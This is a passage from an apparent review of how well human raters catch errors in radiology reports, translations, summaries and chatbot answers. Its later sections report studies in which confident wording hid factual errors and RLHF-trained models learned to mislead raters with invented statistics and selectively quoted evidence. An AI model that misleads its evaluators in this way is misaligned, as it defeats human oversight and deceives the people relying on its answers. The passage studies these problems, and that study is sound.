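Six of the radiologists worked in a condition designed to mirror a prompt with worked examples. The two residents in that condition caught left–right errors 29 times out of 36, compared with 12 out of 36 for the two residents in the other condition. If the radiologists also saw the examples, this may be because one example was a left–right error, so they knew to look for that kind of mistake. With only two residents in each condition, the gap could equally be due to differences between the individual residents.

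Detection rates vary widely in other radiology studies. In one that Shen and colleagues cite, human readers found 33 to 69 per cent of the factual errors in reports on head scans. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports, in which senior radiologists caught 89 per cent of planted errors and less experienced radiologists caught 80 per cent. The planted errors included spelling mistakes, so these two rates don't apply only to changes of meaning.

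Many researchers expect omissions to be the hardest errors to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, points out that a clinician has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is present. The radiologists detected omissions about as often as inserted words, with pooled hit rates of 62 and 63 per cent. But their task made omissions easier to see, because a finding left out of the impression still appears a few lines above, and dropping "no" from "no fracture" makes the report contradict itself. A clinician checking notes of a conversation can compare them only with memory.

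Readers in these experiments also expected errors, and the test had 64 per 100 reports. When Shen and colleagues ran a model on 800 routine reports, it found 117 real errors, or about 15 per 100. They warn that the hit rates from the test do not estimate everyday performance.

The study also tested a more natural set of 60 errors, taken from reports that had failed quality control at two other hospitals. One resident found 62 per cent of them and one attending found 72 per cent, so the planted errors were apparently not much harder or easier to find than real ones. However, somebody had already caught every error in this set, so it could not include the errors that quality control misses, which are the ones most like subtle meaning changes.

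### Planted errors in translation

For *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), researchers made versions of translations that each contained a single error, such as a modern sense of a word in place of the classical one. Human checkers judged whether the edits had worked as intended. They agreed on only 67 per cent of the cases they checked (kappa 0.58), although each case had only one change to look at. The researchers kept 1,031 clear errors and discarded the doubtful ones, which is sensible but also removes the borderline changes that raters find hardest to judge.

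That test measures automatic metrics, and *INVAR-Agri* also tests language models rather than people. Its researchers altered numbers, units, negations and obligations in farm machinery manuals in 24 languages, and added harmless edits to count false alarms. One set-up found 19 per cent of the planted errors before training and 91 per cent after, but even then it caught only 62 per cent of wrong units. A trial giving the same materials to human translators would show how often they catch each kind of meaning change and how often they raise false alarms.

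The evidence on human translators comes from cruder errors than subtle changes in meaning. In Kocmi and colleagues' attention check, for example, some raters lowered the score for text containing random words but did not mark those words.

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, found a much larger gap between what raters can see and what they record. They built English-to-Korean documents from segments translated by different systems, which made the documents inconsistent from one sentence to the next. Ten professional translators used ESA to rate these mixed documents and ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. If the translators recorded the inconsistency, the mixed documents should have had more error marks and lower scores. Instead, the average number of marks was practically the same, and the mixed documents scored slightly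 higher (86.9 points versus 86.1).

In a separate check, three raters saw 102 pairs of passages, each with one consistent and one mixed passage, and were asked which read like a single translator's work. They were right in 87 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues conclude that annotators can detect the inconsistency but the annotation procedure fails to capture it. In ESA, annotators mark errors and give a score segment by segment, and the form has no obvious place to record a sentence that is fine on its own but doesn't match its neighbours.

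The procedure is probably part of the explanation, but the check doesn't show that the annotators noticed the inconsistency while they were rating. It is much easier to pick the odd passage from a pair after being asked about consistency than to spot the problem unprompted. To find out what the ten translators had noticed, the researchers would have had to ask them after each document whether anything had seemed out of place.

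## Crowd workers compared with experts

Professional translators are expensive, so evaluation campaigns have often hired crowd workers, who are online raters without training in translation. The saving is worthwhile only if crowd workers catch most of the errors that professionals catch. Freitag and colleagues tested this by comparing the two groups' ratings of the same translations.

### The same translations, two kinds of rater

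The translations came from WMT's 2020 news evaluation and covered 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. For each language pair, Freitag and colleagues chose ten complete translations. People had produced three of the German versions and two of the English ones, and machine translation systems had produced the rest. The researchers collected three new sets of ratings and compared them with WMT's official ones:

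| Ratings | Raters | Scale | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, English–German | 100 researchers and translators | 0–100 | 0.47 |
| Official, Chinese–English | 115 crowd workers | 0–100 | 0.86 |
| Crowd | 276 crowd workers for German, 70 for Chinese | 0–6 | 1 |
| Professional | 6 translators per language pair | 0–6 | 3 |
| MQM | 6 other translators per language pair | Error marks | 3 |

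On the 0–6 scale, a 2 means the translation preserves some of the meaning, a 4 means it preserves most of it, and a 6 means the meaning and grammar are perfect. Crowd workers and professionals both used this scale, so a difference between their scores should come from the raters. The procedure should account for any difference between the two sets of professional scores.

These are some of the average scores for English–German (for MQM, lower is better):

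| Translation | Crowd | Professional | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Second human | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best system | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst system | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd's average scores for the ten translations lie within half a point of each other, while the professionals' span almost two points. The professionals scored the best human translation only 0.15 points lower than the crowd did, but the worst machine translation 1.53 points lower. If the professionals were stricter overall, these two gaps would be about the same size. The crowd was lenient specifically towards machine output, which suggests that it overlooked errors there.

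Crowd workers who underrate the differences between translations could still rank them correctly. Ten translations form 45 pairs, and the published averages are enough to count how many pairs each group ordered the same way as MQM. Random guessing would match MQM on about half of the pairs.

| Ratings | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd, 0–6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
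| Professional, 0–6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

(WMT did not rate one of the Chinese–English human translations, which leaves 36 pairs. The professionals' missing pair there is a tie.)

The English–German crowd ranked the translations nearly as well as the professionals did. The Chinese–English crowd did little better than guessing, but eight of its ten average scores lie between 4.99 and 5.11, so chance probably decided the order of many pairs. More worryingly, this crowd ranked one of the two human translations seventh, below five systems, while the professionals ranked both above every system by a clear margin.

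### What else differed between the groups

The design does not isolate expertise completely, because each segment had one crowd rating but three professional ones. Having fewer ratings makes an average less precise, which could change the ranking of similar systems, but it would not bias the crowd toward machine output.

Practice may explain some of the difference between the professionals and the crowd workers. Each professional rated about 7,000 English–German segments, while the average crowd worker rated about 51. The professionals also rated all ten translations of every document they received, so they saw the same source sentences repeatedly and could learn from one translation what was wrong with another.

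The official ratings are weaker evidence about crowds than they appear. For Chinese–English, raters compared each translation with a human reference translation and did not see the source. They could easily mistake correct wording for an error because it differed from the reference, and the human translation they rated came last of the nine. For English–German, the official raters were researchers and translators, yet they agreed with MQM on fewer pairs than the crowd did. Their ratings covered less than half as many segments, and different documents for different systems, so the sampling may explain this as much as the raters do. Many automatic metrics (programs that score translations) agreed with MQM better than the official human scores did.

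The ratings put the systems in almost the same order whether the professionals used a simple score or MQM. The choice of procedure mattered more for individual segments, where the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was only about 0.5 (Kendall's tau, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation).

Even with professional raters, it takes many ratings to produce a stable ranking. Freitag and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their MQM data and checked how well each sample reproduced the full ranking. To reach an expected tau of 0.9, which means about two pairs in the wrong order when there are ten translations to rank, they needed 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. These figures measure only how many ratings it takes to reproduce the professionals' own ranking, so they would be the same if all the professionals overlooked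 the same errors.

### A good translation in unusual words

Linguists produced one of the German human translations by paraphrasing an existing translation as much as possible, using synonyms and different sentence structures. The official raters ranked it last of the ten, and the crowd ranked it fifth, behind two systems. The professionals ranked it third with both procedures, ahead of every system.

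Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. Raters can check a literal translation almost word by word, but with the paraphrase they have to work out whether a differently built sentence says the same thing. Raters who struggle with that will mark down harmless changes of style and pass literal translations that contain a wrong word. Still, the paraphrase deserved part of its lower score, because the rewording had apparently changed the meaning in places. The professionals gave it an accuracy penalty of 0.91, compared with 0.47 and 0.58 for the other two human versions and 1.40 for the best system.

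### The dispute over human parity

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. Bilingual crowd workers scored single sentences in random order, and the scores for the system and for professional translators did not differ significantly. The researchers had defined parity as the absence of such a difference, so parity is easier to reach when raters notice fewer errors.

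Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had new raters rank Microsoft's translation, the professional translation and an older Google Translate output. Two were professional translators, and the other three were language technology researchers who spoke native Chinese and advanced English but had no translation qualifications. All five saw the sentences in order, with the neighbouring source sentences on screen.

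For texts originally written in Chinese, the professionals ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's, but the non-experts did not. Both groups could tell that Google's output was much worse. On the scale that Toral and colleagues computed from the rankings, Microsoft's translation was 18 per cent of the way from the human translation to Google's for the professionals, and 11 per cent for the non-experts. The professionals also agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13), though both values are low.

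With only five raters, individual differences could explain much of the professionals' advantage. Some of it may also come from a better command of English, since one of the professionals was a native English speaker and all three non-experts were native Chinese speakers.

Castilho and colleagues ran an earlier comparison in 2017, with actual crowd workers and 11 languages. As Toral and colleagues summarise it, the crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did and corrected very little when asked to edit them. Castilho and colleagues suggested that non-experts may miss subtle differences, and that they tend to accept translations that would be hard to repair.

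Professional translators do not always see the difference between machine and human translations either. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked only professional translators whether Microsoft's translation or a human one better expressed the meaning of the source. With single sentences, the translators chose the machine translation in 50 per cent of cases and the human one in 41 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. With whole articles, they chose the machine translation in 37 per cent of cases and the human one in 52 per cent, a significant difference.

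Some errors are almost impossible to notice in a single sentence. In one article, the system called the same app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name looks plausible by itself, so a rater who sees the sentences separately cannot notice the inconsistency, and expertise helps little.

Preferences alone cannot prove that the crowd had missed real errors, since professionals might simply favour the style of other professionals. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, therefore counted errors in 150 sentences. A bilingual member of the team checked them in context without knowing who or what had produced each version. The number of sentences with each kind of error was:

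| Error | Human translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 51 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 56 |
| Name | 16 | 30 |
| Word order | 1 | 17 |
| Any error | 81 | 118 |

All five differences are statistically significant, though they are based on one person's judgement. Many of the wrong and missing words were grammatical errors. Among those that affected meaning, the counts were 33 versus 48 for wrong words and 22 versus 34 for missing words, and neither difference was significant.

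The same team commissioned a second human translation, which an editor had polished to sound natural. Meaningful words were missing from 62 of its sentences. In one, the editor had dropped that a series of meetings was recent. Professional translators compared the two human versions sentence by sentence and judged the unpolished one more faithful in 57 per cent of cases and the polished one in 33 per cent. They evidently noticed much of the loss, although the polished text read well.

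In 2018, WMT raters scored an English–Czech system above a human translation. In 2019, the organisers let raters see whole documents and used only texts originally written in the source language, because translated text tends to be simpler and easier for machines to translate. The same system then scored significantly below the human translation.

### Pooling and screening

Researchers who support crowdsourcing combine many ratings and discard the careless ones. They do not claim that one crowd worker is as good as one professional. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues describe two influential studies of this kind. In 2009, Callison-Burch found that the combined judgements of bilingual crowd workers were "very similar" to those of experts, and in 2017, Graham and colleagues concluded that crowds could evaluate translation systems with proper quality control. But the "experts" in the 2009 study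 were developers of translation systems, who may not have been expert translators, and the 2017 study used translations from 2012. Older systems made many obvious errors, so these results may not apply to fluent modern output.

Pooling works well against some kinds of error and not at all against others. Suppose a rater's score is the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + shared bias + individual noise

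Averaging the scores of *n* independent raters divides the typical size of the noise by √*n*, so 100 raters reduce it to a tenth, but averaging doesn't reduce any bias the raters share. If the professionals' averages in Freitag and colleagues' experiment are close to the truth, the crowd overrated the best German system by 1.16 points and the best human translation by only 0.15. A crowd ten times as large would have produced less noisy averages, but the gap between the system and the human translation would still have been about 0.2, compared with 1.2 in the professionals' ratings.

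If a bias is similar for every system, the systems stay in the same order, as they mostly did for English–German. A pooled ranking is therefore useful for choosing between systems, but it gives little evidence about whether a crowd worker would notice that a particular summary had dropped the word "may".

Screening deals with careless and dishonest raters. Moorkens and Georgakopoulou (2017), in *Recent Developments*, describe problems with such raters in a large crowdsourcing project on translated course material, the same project that produced Castilho and colleagues' comparison. Some workers submitted blanks or random symbols, opened several accounts, or pasted the source into Google Translate. The organisers responded with test questions, a minimum time per page and automatic alerts, and they displayed the source as an image to prevent copying. Some workers also gave a translation a low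 score but corrected nothing. They may have noticed errors without correcting them, so the crowd's lack of editing may not be purely a failure to notice errors.

Passing the usual attention checks is much easier than detecting a subtle meaning change. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk shuffled most of the words in some translations and checked that raters preferred the intact version. This is a good test of whether raters are reading, and even one professional translator failed it, so they replaced that translator's ratings of whole documents. But a rater can pass it without looking at the source. A stricter screening test would include segments with fluent errors, such as a changed number or a missing condition, among faithful ones.

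### Later campaigns

Freitag and colleagues' results are for systems from 2020, and evaluation practice has changed since. WMT's competition for automatic metrics has used MQM as its human standard since 2021, and WMT's main evaluation has adopted ESA. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers could not afford human ratings for every submission from the 36 teams, so they typically selected 18 systems per language pair and ranked the others by automatic score. *Pearmut* (2026) lists the report on the 2026 evaluation under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", which suggests that raters now compare several translations at once.

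Kocmi and colleagues argue that ESA does not require MQM specialists, which is a narrower claim than saying anyone can do it. Their first ESA campaign used eight bilingual annotators and their second used ten translators, all native German speakers rather than anonymous crowd workers.

The argument holds for ranking systems but not for finding errors. The bilingual group's marks covered only 29 per cent of those in the earlier, high-quality MQM campaign, but the experienced MQM professionals whom Kocmi and colleagues hired for a new run covered only 32 per cent. Both figures are too high, because a segment where the high-quality campaign marked nothing counts as fully covered. Experience with MQM, at least, did not help the professionals find many more of these errors.

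### What expertise supplies

Experts usually know both languages well, are used to checking a translation against its source, and take more time than crowd workers. Because these advantages tend to occur together, it is hard to tell which matters most.

Raters need to know the source language, but that is not enough. The non-experts in Toral and colleagues' study were native speakers of the source language and still did not distinguish the human translation from Microsoft's machine translation.

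Hiring professional translators does not guarantee reliable annotation either. In Popov and colleagues' comparison of English–Russian annotations, the in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as WMT's raters. The in-house evaluators needed no degree or experience in translation, whereas *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes WMT's raters that year as professional translators.

The in-house evaluators spent longer on each segment, which may explain why they found more errors, but marking more errors also takes longer. An experiment that gave similar raters different amounts of time would help show whether extra time leads raters to find more errors. The extra examples in the evaluators' guidelines may also have shown them what to look for.

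Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, offer a better test of training, because experts and untrained evaluators followed the same detailed procedure. The material was 600 English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 and 2025 evaluations. Three professional linguists marked each one. The researchers used two linguists' marks as the standard and measured the third linguist and the other groups against them:

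| Raters | Experts' marks found | Experts' serious marks found | Own marks matching an expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 47% | 65% | 44% |
| Untrained, two translations at once | 39% | 56% | 47% |
| Untrained, one translation at a time | 32% | 50% | 46% |
| WMT's raters | 12% | 27% | 62% |

These percentages are mainly useful for comparing the groups. They are not shares of all real errors, because the first row shows how far experts agree with each other. Careful evaluators without translation training came within eight points of the expert when they saw two translations of each source together. The gap was twice as large when they saw only one translation at a time, so showing two together closed about half of it.

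WMT's raters, who used ESA, found far fewer errors, but their marks were the most likely to match an expert's. This would be expected if they reported only the errors they were sure of, or only the ones that were easy to see. More than a third of their marks had no match, but some of those may be real errors that the experts missed.

Training seemed to help beyond the effects of time and care, especially with serious errors, though the experts also worked for longer. At the same pace, experts would need about 3,500 hours to mark 10,000 segments, or 21 minutes per segment, and would cost about $49,000. The untrained evaluators would need less than half the time and cost $6,500.

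At those prices, seven untrained evaluators cost less than one expert. Pooling all their marks might work better than averaging their scores. If two evaluators each found 56 per cent of the serious errors and missed errors independently, both would miss only 19 per cent (0.44 × 0.44). Real evaluators tend to miss the same subtle errors, so the gain would be smaller, and someone would have to sort through more false alarms with each added evaluator. Language models can cost less than untrained evaluators. In *Beyond Prompts*, a combination of three models found 82 per cent of the experts' serious marks, and 46 per cent of all its marks matched an expert's, at a cost of about $1,700 per 10,000 segments.

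With better systems, more careful rating no longer always favors human translations. It moved them up the ranking in the parity dispute and in Freitag and colleagues' experiment, but Popov and colleagues found almost the opposite when they compared one human translation with seven leading systems from 2024. WMT's raters gave the human translation the lowest error penalty of the eight, but the slower professional translators gave two systems lower penalties, and the in-house evaluators gave three systems lower ones. The third system was made by Yandex, where most of the researchers work. The professionals also scored accuracy and fluency separately, and Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators while still sounding less natural. A preference for the human version is therefore no longer a reliable sign that raters are paying attention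 to meaning.

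## Summaries, chat answers and the effect of confident wording

A translator checking a sentence has the original and can compare the two almost word by word. Someone checking a summary may have to search several pages for the passage behind a claim, and someone checking a chatbot's answer often has no source and must look up the facts. Errors are therefore easier to miss in summaries and chat answers. False alarms are also more likely, because a rater who can't find support for a true statement may mark it as wrong.

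### Summaries of long texts

Subtle meaning changes are common in model summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. Most of the models broadened the original conclusions even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three of them, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten date from early 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

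In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested how well people catch errors in summaries of fiction. They had three models summarise each of 32 short stories from Reddit, averaging about 770 words, and asked raters whether the events and details in each summary matched the story. A summary counted as faithful if at least three of four raters said it was. By this rule, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, passed 97 per cent of the summaries, while freelancers from Upwork passed 64 per cent. Subbiah and colleagues themselves judged 45 per cent to be faithful, although their later results imply 55 per cent. On either figure, the Mechanical Turk workers missed nearly all the unfaithful summaries.

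Three Upwork freelancers then did the task more carefully, judging every sentence separately and justifying each error they reported. Their kappa was 0.85, far higher than translators usually reach. Many researchers would have treated such labels as the truth, but Subbiah and colleagues checked them. Three of the researchers labelled the same 96 summaries and discussed their disagreements, having initially agreed on only 46 per cent of them. The published rates are enough to reconstruct how the two sets of labels compare:

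| | Researchers found an error | Researchers passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers found an error | 24 | 11 | 35 |
| Freelancers passed it | 19 | 42 | 61 |
| Total | 43 | 53 | 96 |

The researchers found errors in 19 summaries that the freelancers had passed, and overlooked 11 that the freelancers had flagged. The overlap formula used earlier for translators gives a detection rate of 56 per cent for the freelancers, who caught 24 of the 43 summaries the researchers flagged, and 69 per cent for the researchers, who caught 24 of the 35 the freelancers flagged. These estimates are close to those for professional translators and have the same weaknesses.

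In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and then cuts out her heart to eat it. The summary says that he dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. The freelancers missed this error, although it is obvious once somebody points it out. Each sentence of the summary has some support in the story's opening, so a rater has to keep the ending in mind to notice it.

Subbiah and colleagues called an error hard if only two of the three freelancers marked it. Errors were hard in 6 of the 15 faulty summaries by older models and in 15 of the 20 by newer ones. This fits the idea that better models make mistakes that are harder to notice, but the newer models also summarised different and longer stories.

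Published datasets of human labels contain many mistakes too. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four language models relabel samples from datasets used to test automatic fact-checkers. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers settled the correct label without seeing either answer. They found mistakes in 16.9 per cent of the labels for summaries and 21.2 per cent of those for dialogue. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody rechecked labels that the models agreed with. Some of the mistakes were false alarms, so these figures don't measure how often raters missed an error. For example, one statement that Hillary Clinton was the nominee in 2016 was rejected, although the source said so.

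### Marks that are not errors

False alarms are easier to study when raters mark the exact words they object to. For *LLMs as Span Annotators*, crowd workers marked errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from tables of data. The researchers screened the workers first, and only 50 of 230 passed the qualifying test. Even so, when the researchers inspected 108 of the marks, they judged just 45.3 per cent to be correct:

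| Verdict | Marks |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partly correct | 4 |
| Wrong category | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Undecidable | 7 |

Only the 31 incorrect marks, or 29 per cent, were clear false alarms, because a mark in the wrong category can still point to a real problem. The inspection did not measure how many errors the workers missed. The researchers' verdicts are also uncertain, because when seven of them marked the same 12 texts, their average F1 was only 0.44.

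Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, got worse results with hotel advertising. They asked 124 crowd workers to compare short model-written "highlights" with the hotel descriptions they were based on, and two workers marked errors in each of 496 pairs. On the strict measure, which required marks to overlap and have the same error type, F1 was 0.199 for longer descriptions and 0.106 for shorter ones. On the lenient measure, which counted any overlap, it was 0.340 and 0.284.

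Carelessness explains some of this. Only 24 per cent of the workers passed both attention checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai with views of the Hudson River. The F1 figures must include the workers who failed, since covering 496 pairs twice takes all 124 workers at eight pairs each.

The workers also marked many things that were not errors. Experts at the hotel-search company trivago examined 60 of the marks and found that 32 were mistaken. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in the description marked it as unsupported, even though the researchers had encouraged them to use the browser's search function. The problem was worse for longer descriptions. Workers also agreed with each other more on those descriptions, so some of their agreement may consist of making the same mistakes.

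### Assertive and cautious answers

The wording of a claim in a chat answer can affect whether a rater checks it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran the first clear test of this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They asked five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, using five versions of the prompt. Four versions included a hidden instruction about style. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", one told it to be cautious and uncertain, and the other two asked for simple or complex language. The fifth version had no added instruction. The models produced 1,500 answers in total.

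One group of crowd workers marked which kinds of error each answer contained, a second group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The authors also labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes answers in which the model refused to help, and shows how many answers each group thought contained a factual error or an inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that misstates the article.

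| Instruction | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: authors | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd reported fewer factual errors as the text became more assertive, although the authors found more. In cautious answers, the crowd reported 57 per cent as many factual errors as the authors, but in assertive ones only 9 per cent as many. Complex language had no such effect on the crowd, which reported factual errors in 5.1 per cent of the simple answers and 4.4 per cent of the complex ones.

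Hosking and colleagues compared totals without matching individual errors, so these percentages are not hit rates. Their method of combining ratings probably also exaggerates how often the crowd missed errors. In an earlier experiment with the same basic set-up, they collected four judgements per answer and used the most common one, splitting ties evenly. If each of four raters independently notices an error 20 per cent of the time, the combined label will show it only about 10 per cent of the time. Voting could magnify the effect of tone but not create it, because it affects assertive and cautious answers alike.

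The comparison also depends on the authors' labels being right. The authors knew the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The 300 examples are spread over five versions, with only about 60 for each, so the gap between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent is about two answers. Assertive answers may therefore not have contained more errors than ordinary ones. The gap between the crowd and the authors is much larger, and a few wrong labels could not explain it.

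Haste probably contributed to the misses. The instructions were to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a worker had to read a request and two answers and check each answer for seven kinds of error. That left no time to look up every claim, so workers may well have checked mainly the ones that sounded doubtful.

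Overall quality scores correlated more strongly with assertiveness (0.68) than with complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, because good answers may sound more confident. Refusals may also explain part of the correlation. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 per cent, and raters marked refusals down more than any other fault. If the correlation includes refusals, it overstates how much raters like a confident tone for its own sake.

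In the earlier experiment, with 900 outputs, factual errors had little effect on overall scores even when other workers had marked them. Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers mark errors and another score the same outputs, then calculated how much each type of error lowered the score. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it far less than refusals did. The second group either did not notice these errors or did not mind them much.

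Raters' impressions of one quality also affect how they judge another. As an attention check, some workers saw an answer to a different request. They correctly marked it as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in it, although an answer to the wrong question is no less likely to be true. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar over three rounds of chatbot evaluation. Evaluators confused correctness with relevance and consistency, and relied more on fluency and structure as the tasks became denser.

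If a poor first impression makes raters suspect nonexistent errors, a good one could make them overlook real ones. In-house annotators also disagree more about facts than about style. In *REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025), three people compared pairs of Russian chat answers and chose the first answer, the second, both good or both bad. At least two of the three agreed in 96.2 per cent of cases on fluency and 89.3 per cent on factuality, though three people choosing at random among the four options would do so 62.5 per cent of the time.

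### Models trained to win approval

Hosking and colleagues told their models to sound confident. A model might also learn to be convincing without being told to, if its training rewards answers that people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes errors harder to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward meant to imitate human ratings.

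In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and at an ordinary reading speed they would have got through about a fifth of it. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

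Wen and colleagues compared the models' outputs before and after RLHF, using 250 questions per task. For the reading task, they tried two rewards, one modelled on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chat answers. For programming, the reward was passing two simple tests, because raters tended to write only a few simple tests. The table shows how often raters accepted a wrong output. Wen and colleagues call this the false-positive rate, but in error detection it is called the miss rate.

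| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' accuracy barely changed, but raters' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first reading condition, the raters' verdicts on the trained model were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

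The raters became worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. If they had only become more trusting, they would also have accepted more of the correct outputs, but the published averages imply that they accepted these about as often as before, or less often. Lack of effort does not explain the decline either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

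The raters' comments suggest that, before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited invented evidence that made no sense. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more believable. Some arguments quoted real but selectively chosen parts of the passage, which could mislead even a rater who checked the quotations. The model's wrong programs also became harder to read and more often passed all the tests raters wrote.

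### The dispute over Wen and colleagues' training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and published their criticisms in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. During training, the model therefore had little chance of working out the right answer and the reward model could not identify one, so the model could learn only to sound persuasive.

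Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general-preference reward with longer passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original training it had fallen as the reward rose. They attribute that fall to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The original fall must therefore have depended partly on the older model or on the lack of reasoning.

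Wen and colleagues reply in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that truncation is common in training software and that they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That is a fair description of many raters. But as Chandna and colleagues note, the original paper does not mention the restriction and presents the training as standard practice.

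The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, at least for the reading task. It applies less to programming. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions there, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if truncation explained most of the effect. The finding about raters remains largely intact, since nobody has repeated the human experiment. Whatever led the models to write as they did, people with the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. They accepted a much smaller share of the wrong answers from models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness.

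### Why approval and misses can rise together

Training a model to produce answers like those raters approve can raise the raters' miss rate, even if the raters never change. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Half contain plain errors, which a rater catches 80 per cent of the time, and half contain subtle errors, which the rater catches 20 per cent of the time. The rater approves 10 answers with plain errors and 40 with subtle ones, missing half of the total. If developers then train the model on the approved answers, and its wrong answers come to have the same mix, 80 per cent will contain subtle errors. The same rater will then miss 68 per cent of all the wrong answers (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80).

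Confident wording adds to this because it gives raters no hint about which claims to check, whereas a phrase such as "I am not certain, but" marks a claim as doubtful. Raters who are short of time then have to judge the answer by how it sounds. Style can also win approval despite errors. In a study by Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute this preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

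The models in these experiments are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023, and Wen and colleagues used small ones with seven billion parameters. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot, as the newer models' story summaries suggest. Raters who rarely encounter errors may also stop looking for them.

Lost hedges could be especially hard to catch because the error also makes the sentence more assertive, which might make raters less suspicious. Changing "may reduce the risk of stroke" to "reduces the risk of stroke" is an example. The experiments do not settle this, because Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of whole answers and Wen and colleagues changed whole arguments. A direct test would give raters an article and a summary that differ in a single hedge, and compare how often they notice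 a dropped hedge with how often they notice an added one. Both changes are the same size, but only dropping the hedge makes the text sound more certain.

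## From comparing two outputs to preference data

Raters produce preference labels by choosing the better of two outputs, which may be easier than judging one output alone. If one summary reads "The drug may reduce the risk of stroke" and the other reads "The drug reduces the risk of stroke", the contrast shows a rater which word to check against the article. But a rater who misses the difference still has to choose, and that choice looks the same in the training data as an informed one.

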